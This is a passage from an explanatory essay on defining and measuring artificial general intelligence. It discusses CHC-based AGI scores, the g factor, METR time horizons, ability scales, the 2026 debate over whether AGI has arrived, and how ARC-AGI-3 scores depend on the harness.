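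According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid for having only two columns for generality, narrow and general, and proposed five degrees based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), applies these degrees to AI agents, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf. Five degrees describe a continuum better than two, but someone still has to list the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) begins to do this for the Levels of AGI with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, so human abilities determine what is measured as well as the scale.

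### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did produce a list. To count as AGI under their definition, a machine needs mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human cognition. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI:

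| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because they could not keep learning from experience. They could take in a long document during a conversation, but they retained nothing from it afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on their project page, so the scores don't cover the much stronger models of late 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand because the definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed dataset, but two graders might disagree.

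The definition doesn't require a machine to work like a brain, but it includes tasks based on several human traits. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory also covers smell, touch and bodily movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues derived the ten machine abilities from sixteen human ones by removing six, mainly physical and sensory abilities. They kept sight and hearing. A deaf and blind professor would lose at least 20 points, and so would an equally capable machine that worked only with text. The speed tests include moving a mouse pointer, and the knowledge questions include "Who's the president of the United States?"

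Equal weights are a choice too. Hendrycks and colleagues call theirs one of many possible configurations and warn that a machine with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole, and it therefore compares models under different ways of averaging the abilities. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero because each has a zero somewhere, although their totals differ by 30 points when the scores are added.

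The 100-point threshold requires full marks on everything, so a machine could far exceed any professor at mathematics and still not qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived, finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard for this reason. It credits the standard with naming its reference group precisely. It also separates the psychological theory, which nobody designed for judging AI, from the later decisions about tests, weights and pass marks, which their makers should disclose.

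### What g can and cannot show

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlated scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman began this work in 1904, when he proposed the g factor to explain why people's scores on different mental tests rise together. According to Krakauer, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests.

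Factor analysis can show that scores rise and fall together, but not that a single ability causes this. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that memory, eyesight and patience are unrelated. One test depends equally on memory and eyesight, another on eyesight and patience, and a third on patience and memory. Each pair of tests shares one of these abilities, so their scores correlate at 0.5, and a single factor accounts for two thirds of the variation even though no ability affects all three tests. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain it. Thomson and others accept a limited form of the first and deny the second.

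In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence, as something measurable, is what the tests test. He offered this as a starting point for research, but critics have quoted it ever since as an admission of circularity, because it defines intelligence by the tests when a good test is supposed to be one that measures intelligence. The usual reply is that g only summarizes test scores, as a consumer price index summarizes prices without causing any of them. This answers the objection, since a summary only has to be useful, not explanatory, and g does predict people's job performance, education and health.

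But if g merely summarises a set of tests, it can't determine which tests belong in the set. For people this hardly matters, because separately designed sets of tests produce g scores that correlate above 0.95. The choice of tests may matter more for machines. Krakauer collected results for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks and found a strong general factor, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among the 19 models with complete scores on five of the benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning appeared. The fall is weak evidence at best, because the last group has only four models. The high figures are also hard to interpret, because newer models tend to be better at everything and all the models train on overlapping text,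 so their scores would correlate across benchmarks even without a shared general ability.

g describes variation within a population, not how general an individual is. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no variation to analyse and therefore no g, however many things each person could do.

### Human working time as a unit

The time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is based on how long people take on tasks rather than how well they score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks and estimated how long a task could be before a model failed half the time. The tasks took people from 1 second to 30 hours. One task, which took about 3 seconds, was to pick out a shell script among four file names, and another, which took 8 hours, was to speed up a program for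 testing financial trades. The timings came from more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

Each model then attempted each of the 170 tasks about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A typical model's horizon at 80 per cent success is about a fifth as long, which for o3 would be 22 minutes. A curve with that slope gives o3 roughly a 22 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

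GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and the horizons of leading models then doubled about every seven months before growth sped up. On Time Horizon 1.1, METR's early 2026 update with longer tasks, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human measurements have lagged behind this growth. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less.

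Human time has two weaknesses as a unit. First, it depends on whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. Second, equal proportional increases in human time don't make tasks harder for machines by equal amounts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects claims about the speed of progress more than the ranking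 of models.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the time people take as a common measure for very different tasks, but points out that it has limits. Some simple spatial reasoning is quick for people but hard for models, and models can quickly do some work that would take people an extremely long time. METR's measure works as well as it does partly because its tasks come from software and related research, where work that takes people longer is usually also harder for models.

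### Scales based on how rare a solver is

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales meant to fit any kind of intelligence, including scales for logical reasoning, modelling other minds and knowledge of natural science. Each scale has a description of every level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 test questions on every scale. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be level 4 for modelling minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

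A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions where that demand dominates. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding many hard questions to the test would lower the model's percentage of correct answers (from 62% to below 40% in one calculation) but leave the 4.3 unchanged. Unlike a score from factor analysis, the 4.3 also doesn't depend on how other models do. A system's abilities across the scales help explain its failures. For example, a system with a reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that demands 4, however much it knows.

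The scales leave out several human traits that Hendrycks and colleagues kept. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed poorly suited to describing machines, and they built on a taxonomy that draws on research on animals and AI as well as people. But the spacing of the levels still depends on humans. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to primary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using statistics on how many people reach each stage, Zhou and colleagues estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question of level l, so everyone can answer a level 1 question and one person in 10,000 can answer a level 5 question. They then applied this estimate to all the other scales as a rule of thumb.

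Their formal version needs a correction. It assigns each question the highest level l at which at least 95 per cent of samples of 10^l people include someone who solves it. But larger samples are more likely to include a solver, so there is no highest level. If "highest" is changed to "lowest", a question that one person in 100 can solve is at level 3, which agrees with the rule of thumb.

A rule of thumb from school statistics may not hold for other abilities, such as spatial reasoning. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to calibrate each scale to the world population. They took results from school tests and other studies, described the people tested to a language model and asked it to estimate how the world population would do on the same questions. When they predicted a whole sample's results from those of a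 subgroup, the best versions of the method made small errors. The estimates for the world population have no such check, and they rely on a language model to calibrate a scale for language models. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

### How far the horsepower comparison holds

Romero and colleagues liken their project to James Watt's work on horsepower, which made it possible to compare a mill with a light bulb. They add that many physical units started from familiar reference points, including the metre, which began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Lengths do not depend on the Earth, so if human scores are only units, a definition that uses them should not depend on humans either.

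For a single quantity, this is right. If METR had timed people who were exactly ten times slower on every task, every model's horizon would be ten times longer and their order would stay the same. But an overall score combines several abilities, and then the human unit fixes how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose that Ann can do 10 sums a minute and recall 20 words, while Ben can do 20 sums and recall 10 words. Each machine's score is the average of its two results, measured as multiples of what one of them can do:

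| | Sums a minute | Words recalled | Score with Ann as the unit | Score with Ben as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 100 | 10 | (10 + 0.5) / 2 = 5.25 | (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 |
| Machine 2 | 20 | 60 | (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 | (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, even though the machines, tasks and equal weights are the same. Choosing Ann or Ben as the scale affects the ranking, as choosing a reference machine did for universal intelligence. Horsepower avoids this problem because it measures only power, not a horse's other abilities.

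The time horizon is an intermediate case. It gives a single number, but the tasks are also ordered by how long they take people. Contractors were 5 times slower than maintainers on some problems and 18 times slower on others, so timing different people could change the order of the tasks and conceivably of the models. The 18 ability scales avoid this problem if nobody adds them up, because a profile doesn't require weighing reasoning against knowledge.

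Changing the list of tasks can affect a comparison more than changing the unit, as the example of machines X and Y showed, but it can't reverse every comparison. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, so dropping some abilities or weighting them differently could eliminate the gap but couldn't put GPT-4 ahead.

### Whether AGI arrived in 2026

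In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argued in Nature that current AI systems already have general intelligence. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their central claims in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They say that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his colleagues think language models have now given more evidence than we ask of people.

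Several of the philosophers who replied on Daily Nous criticized the standard for general intelligence rather than the evidence. Chen and his colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They later reject the requirement of a body as anthropocentric bias, since people would call a disembodied alien that communicated by radio intelligent. Daniel Story found this puzzling, because their starting definition is itself anthropocentric. Will Conner added that the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent, and the argument is about general intelligence. Both are fair criticisms of the argument as stated. Its defenders could follow Morris and colleagues and exclude physical tasks, but then they would have to defend that choice.

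Tim Maudlin revived Block's table machine to argue that performance alone can't define intelligence. He also argued that judging people and machines differently on the same behaviour isn't bias, because we know that other people have brains like ours and a good inference uses everything we know. Similarly, a shopper who learns that someone has been making convincing imitation fruit should stop trusting a quick look. This argument from background knowledge is better than the one from the table, which Shieber showed couldn't get through a minute of open conversation in our universe. It gives a reason for caution about machines, though the reason weakens as tests get harder to pass by imitation. Maudlin also said that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be quite small, but this assumes that they are unintelligent.

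Nobody can say exactly where general intelligence begins, but that alone doesn't justify critics in denying that a system has it. Clear cases, such as a person who has it and a calculator that doesn't, also can't settle whether a system unlike both has it. GPT-5 could do university mathematics but couldn't store a lasting memory, and no person or calculator has that profile.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, noted that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed, from the imitation game to Wozniak's coffee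 test and the Levels of AGI, and found no generally accepted test for AGI.

The evidence was strong but uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. It scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9 per cent with different software around it. For the imitation game, the comparison relied on results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions. The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A stronger internal model produced the proof that OpenAI proposed for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

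Most of these percentages don't fit the scales above. Solving 41.4 per cent of a benchmark could put a system at the 20th percentile of skilled adults or the 99th, depending on how the adults would do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a test that avoids this problem. It lists ten very different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. Their threshold is clear, but the number eight is arbitrary, as Chen and his colleagues would predict, and so is the choice of ten tasks.

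### Generality by degrees

The word "general" is still meaningful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man not bald, yet some men are clearly bald, and one can be balder than another. Bennett's test for adaptability also works for generality, so a system that can do everything another can do, and more, is the more general of the two. When each system can do something the other can't, people can still check how much the answer depends on the list of tasks. A person beats a calculator on almost any varied list, so the choice of tasks hardly matters. If one language model leads another on half of the reasonable lists, neither is clearly more general, and a single score that ranks them mostly reflects its designer's choices.

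A threshold on a continuum makes sense when something practical depends on it, just as countries set a voting age although people mature gradually. Morris and colleagues associate different risks with different levels. They expect Expert AGI to displace many workers, for example, and think the most extreme dangers are more likely at the levels above it. A regulator could reasonably draw a line at one of these levels, but would first have to specify which tasks and which people to use for the comparison, because Morris and colleagues left both open.

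## How the test is presented to the system

After choosing the tasks, weighting and scale, a tester still has to connect the system to the test. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't specify a language or senses, but the tester has to choose some form for the observations the system receives and the actions it returns. That choice can make the same task easy for one kind of mind and hard for another.

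In one game, two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, never repeating one, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Exactly eight sets of three digits add up to 15. These are the rows, columns and diagonals of a three-by-three magic square, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. People tend to play it much better on the square, where they can see a threat without adding. A program that works from a list of the eight winning sets plays equally well either way. Both versions have the same rules, so the rules don't determine which one a fair test should use.

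### One test for people and a learning program

Javier Insa-Cabrera's group made an early attempt at one test for every kind of mind. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and the simple algorithm Q-learning the same tasks and changed only how the tasks looked. The group's comparison supported Legg and Hutter's doubts about human performance.

Each task took place in a small world of cells, where the player's actions moved it between cells. Two computer-controlled figures, Good and Evil, moved in the same repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, and the player had to work out which was which. A player who moved at random would score zero on average. A full test had seven exercises, from 3 cells and 20 moves up to 9 cells and 80 moves, and took a person about 20 minutes.

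Twenty people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, took the test, and Q-learning took it 20 times. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a picture such as a skull and crossbones would have identified Evil. A green circle with an upward arrow meant a positive reward, and a red circle with a downward arrow meant a negative one. Q-learning received a description of the cells and a number.

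Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only twenty people were tested, but the published statistics imply that their true average was probably between 0.09 below Q-learning's and 0.05 above it, so a large human lead is unlikely. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns.

Either people really are no better than Q-learning at what the test measures, or the test doesn't measure intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose the second explanation because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. They put most of the blame on the weighting, which favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction, and proposed giving more weight to environments that call for accumulated knowledge and social abilities. But the evidence that people are more intelligent than Q-learning comes largely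 from tasks in the human world, so a test written to be free of human content was considered a failure because it disagreed with a human judgement.

The conditions also differed in ways whose net effect is hard to judge. The researchers chose Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 practice sessions each, while the people had only the instructions. But the people could carry what they learned from one exercise to the next, and they already knew what green, red and arrows usually mean.

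### What a system can do and what it shows

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a given task, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. The two can differ, since a nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows and a student who cheats may pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but seldom consider that a model with a bad score might have it.

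The second mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, is to overlook a side condition that held the model back. For example, a researcher can test whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking for the number of the better sentence. Or she can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gave better results. The first method also requires the model to answer questions about grammar, which is a separate skill from following grammatical rules.

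Unequal test conditions can also distort a comparison between people and models. One study found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen later put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

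The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy because humans don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the human one. They argue that the model can add if its method works for new sums. Like Choi, they say that a model can't add if it only looks up memorised sums.

Their remedy is to use human abilities as an initial guide to what to look for, but not as requirements for a machine. They want researchers to alternate between behavioural experiments and studies of a model's internal mechanisms, revising the list of abilities as they go. They think studying the mechanisms is the most direct way to find out whether a side condition caused a failure. This abandons the strict black-box rule, and one dispute they discuss shows why they think that is necessary.

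The dispute concerns puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at these. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' scores dropped when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools. People also have to keep track of positions, but doing so disrupts them less.

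Whether counting is part of the ability or a side condition depends on how one defines reasoning by analogy, and the people who defined it can count a few letters without effort. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the failure arises in the parts of the model that produce its successes, which a tester can't see from outside. But if a model's defenders can blame every failure on a side condition, no result could show that the model lacks an ability. Their explanation is convincing when someone removes the condition and the score rises, as happened in Lampinen's work, and this check needs only inputs and outputs.

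### Habits carried over from testing people

Researchers may not notice that a test favours people, because thinking of a model as a person comes naturally. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a program to find sentences in research abstracts that describe a system as if it were a person. In January 2023, just over 40 per cent of abstracts about large language models contained at least one, and by December 2024 the share was 48 per cent. They trace five assumptions behind this language and collect alternatives to each:

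| Stage | Assumption carried over from humans | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Reading raw bytes instead of pieces of words; reasoning in the model's internal states instead of in sentences |
| Alignment | A safe model must reason about human values | Detailed specifications for each role; methods from control engineering |
| Evaluation | Tests for people suit models | Tests built around weaknesses specific to models; benchmarks that change over time |
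| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour has human-like intentions behind it | Treating the behaviour as role play |
| Everyday use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Structured inputs and guided steps |

For evaluation, they rely on McCoy and colleagues, who argue that tests designed for people reveal the abilities models share with us but miss failures that only models have. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so they tend to do worse on tasks and wordings that are rare in their training text. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, still showed this weakness. McCoy and colleagues recommend identifying the problem a system was trained to solve and using that to predict where the system will fail.

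Ibrahim and Cheng credit human comparisons with much of the field's progress and don't want to abandon them. Their argument still creates a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of general intelligence. A test tailored to language models will find their weaknesses better than a school exam does, but scores from separately tailored tests don't share a scale. A tester therefore has to choose between presenting the test to all systems in the same way and presenting it in the way that suits each one.

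### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games that a person or a model plays without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with a few keys, an undo action or a click on a cell. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, and they avoid even conventions such as green for "go". The game makers rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels.

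The score applies Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning, by counting the moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. In the notation of the paper, h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the system needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Squaring the ratio of baseline moves to the system's moves heavily penalises extra moves. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. A limit of 115 per cent on each level's score stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the total. ARC Prize gives later levels more weight, so in a five-level game the first level counts once and the fifth counts five times.

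Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many moves on levels 2 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 37 per cent. Perfect play on the first four levels would have raised its score to only 10/15, or 67 per cent.

The human baseline comes from paid sessions with several hundred members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. At first, the second-best player on each level set the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence, so the median player among those who completed the level now sets it.

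As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. All ten players finished one public game, but only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games. The test therefore uses human performance both to select games and as the unit for measuring efficiency.

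### Two scores for one model

A model can't press buttons, so it needs a harness, the software that connects it to a test and sets its prompts, memory, tools and reply format. ARC Prize shows people the grid as a picture and gives them buttons and a keyboard. A model receives each grid as text and replies with the name of an action or, for a click, a pair of coordinates.

The foundation at first refused to use special harnesses for its official scores, with good reason. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games and then tested them on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The improvement shows that the text format didn't prevent the model from playing, while the 0 on the other game shows that the harness had supplied a strategy for certain games instead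 of a general ability.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that the official harness had a different kind of flaw, because after every move it discarded the private reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol had written before replying. The model could see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, or roughly forty grids. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a method it calls compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it used the same settings in its own products.

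Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

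When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways. The standard harness lets any company's model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies:

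| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two well-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best in their columns and come from different effort settings. At any one setting, the harness changes the score by at least 35 points. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

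The first row suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. With the effort set to none, the model presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raises its score by more than 60 points. Compaction may account for much of this, but ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately. The score in the standard harness may dip at low effort because a model that doesn't reason in private writes more of its thinking in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

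Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official leaderboard. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score. The benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models well. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2.

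### Which score belongs to the system

TNW distinguishes the "assembled system" that scored 99.9 per cent from the model OpenAI sells, but the 62.7 per cent score also came from an assembled system. Bennett's objection to scoring software on its own applies here, because a model does nothing until other software feeds it text and acts on the reply. The standard harness also determines what the model remembers, so no score measures the model alone.

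A functional definition can be used to score both assemblies, but it doesn't determine which one is GPT-6 Astra. Legg and Hutter define an agent as whatever turns the history so far into the next action. A model that keeps its reasoning and a model that loses it will respond differently to the same history, so they are different agents with separate scores. The black-box rule doesn't settle the question either, because a tester must decide what counts as part of the system before applying it.

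One could credit the model with its best score under any harness, following Morris and colleagues' principle of counting what a system could do. Without a limit, this would give every model full marks on the public games, because ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human solutions. Under Chollet's definition, built-in knowledge of a task counts against the system, so a harness may provide memory but not answers. The adapter meets this standard because its features are general ones that OpenAI developed for long conversations, and they contain nothing about the games.

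The case is less clear for a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code and built its own maze solver and planner for one game. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help, but the model wrote the solver itself. The boundary between model and harness can also move over time. Prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

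A tester can still check whether a harness is general by trying it on tasks its makers never saw, without deciding where the model ends and the harness begins. ARC Prize used this method to find that the Duke harness was not general.

The choice between the two scores also depends on the comparison with people. ARC Prize tries to follow the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that nobody has extra information. But the people who set the baseline remembered what they had been thinking from one button press to the next. A person who forgot their thoughts after each press and had only their own notes would be closer to Astra in the standard harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra was good at taking notes, and invented a compact shorthand to record positions and plans. Note-taking is a useful skill, but the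 people didn't need it to set the baseline.

The standard harness is therefore the better choice for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. But the move count is meant to measure how much experience a system needs to learn something new, and for that purpose the adapter comes closer to the conditions under which people played. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels.

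## Whether choosing the capabilities is a value judgement

ARC Prize could give a good reason for each of its two harnesses, and people who decide which abilities count as intelligence can usually give reasons too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that these reasons are always partly political, social or ethical. They accept values in a definition but object when people present a choice between values as a technical matter, because those who would choose differently then get no say.

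### Intelligence as a thick concept

The argument begins with thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling a guard cruel describes how he treats prisoners and condemns it. Calling him good would evaluate him but describe almost nothing about him, while calling him two metres tall would only describe him. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and others, class intelligence as a thick concept, along with health and well-being.

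Calling something intelligent praises it, and a researcher can't simply ignore the praise and measure the rest, because the evaluation helps to determine what counts as intelligence. Suppose a panel is choosing items for an intelligence test from four abilities: mental long division, remembering who owes whom a favour, lying convincingly and calming a frightened child. Each involves taking in information and using it to reach a goal. The panel can't settle which of them count as intelligence by examining brains. Statistics can't settle it either, because a factor such as g only summarises the tests that somebody has already included. Sooner or later the members will ask which of the four are worth having, and bankers might answer differently from nursery teachers.

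In human intelligence testing, choices about which capabilities count have affected people's lives. Critics cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups' scores more than others'. Disability advocates object that standard tests ignore what a disabled person can do in a wider social setting.

A further argument about AGI doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". Companies are trying to build AGI, and whether a technology is worth building, by whom and for what, is a question of values even if everyone agrees on how to measure it. This argument applies only to definitions that serve as goals for builders, whereas the argument from thick concepts applies to any definition of intelligence.

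### Eight points where definitions diverge

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight choices on which definitions of AGI differ, including whether to count only work that earns money. OpenAI's charter counts only paid work, which implies that unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, matters less. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", which would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

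Another choice is whether physical tasks count. Wozniak's coffee test requires a body, but Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this omission puzzling, because physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones, and they think it reflects a preference for the mental over the physical. A defender could answer that intelligence has always meant something mental, but plumbers and nurses think a great deal while working with their hands, and a test without physical tasks would miss much of that thinking.

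Generality can mean more than one thing. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield looks for it in everyday flexibility, such as bargaining at a market, bringing up children or managing a household budget, more than in the abilities of chess grandmasters and Nobel laureates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doesn't think matching human intelligence requires generality.

The choice of benchmarks is the clearest example of a hidden ranking of capabilities. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while acknowledging that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. This implies that those abilities matter less than translating or writing code, but they didn't explain why. Gary Marcus, by contrast, considers arithmetic and logical reasoning necessary for AGI.

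Definitions also differ on whether intelligence belongs only to individuals. Most benchmarks test one system working alone. Bostrom also counts the combined problem-solving ability of firms, academic communities and humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that some of the unexpected harm from AI products comes from testing systems in isolation and then releasing them among people.

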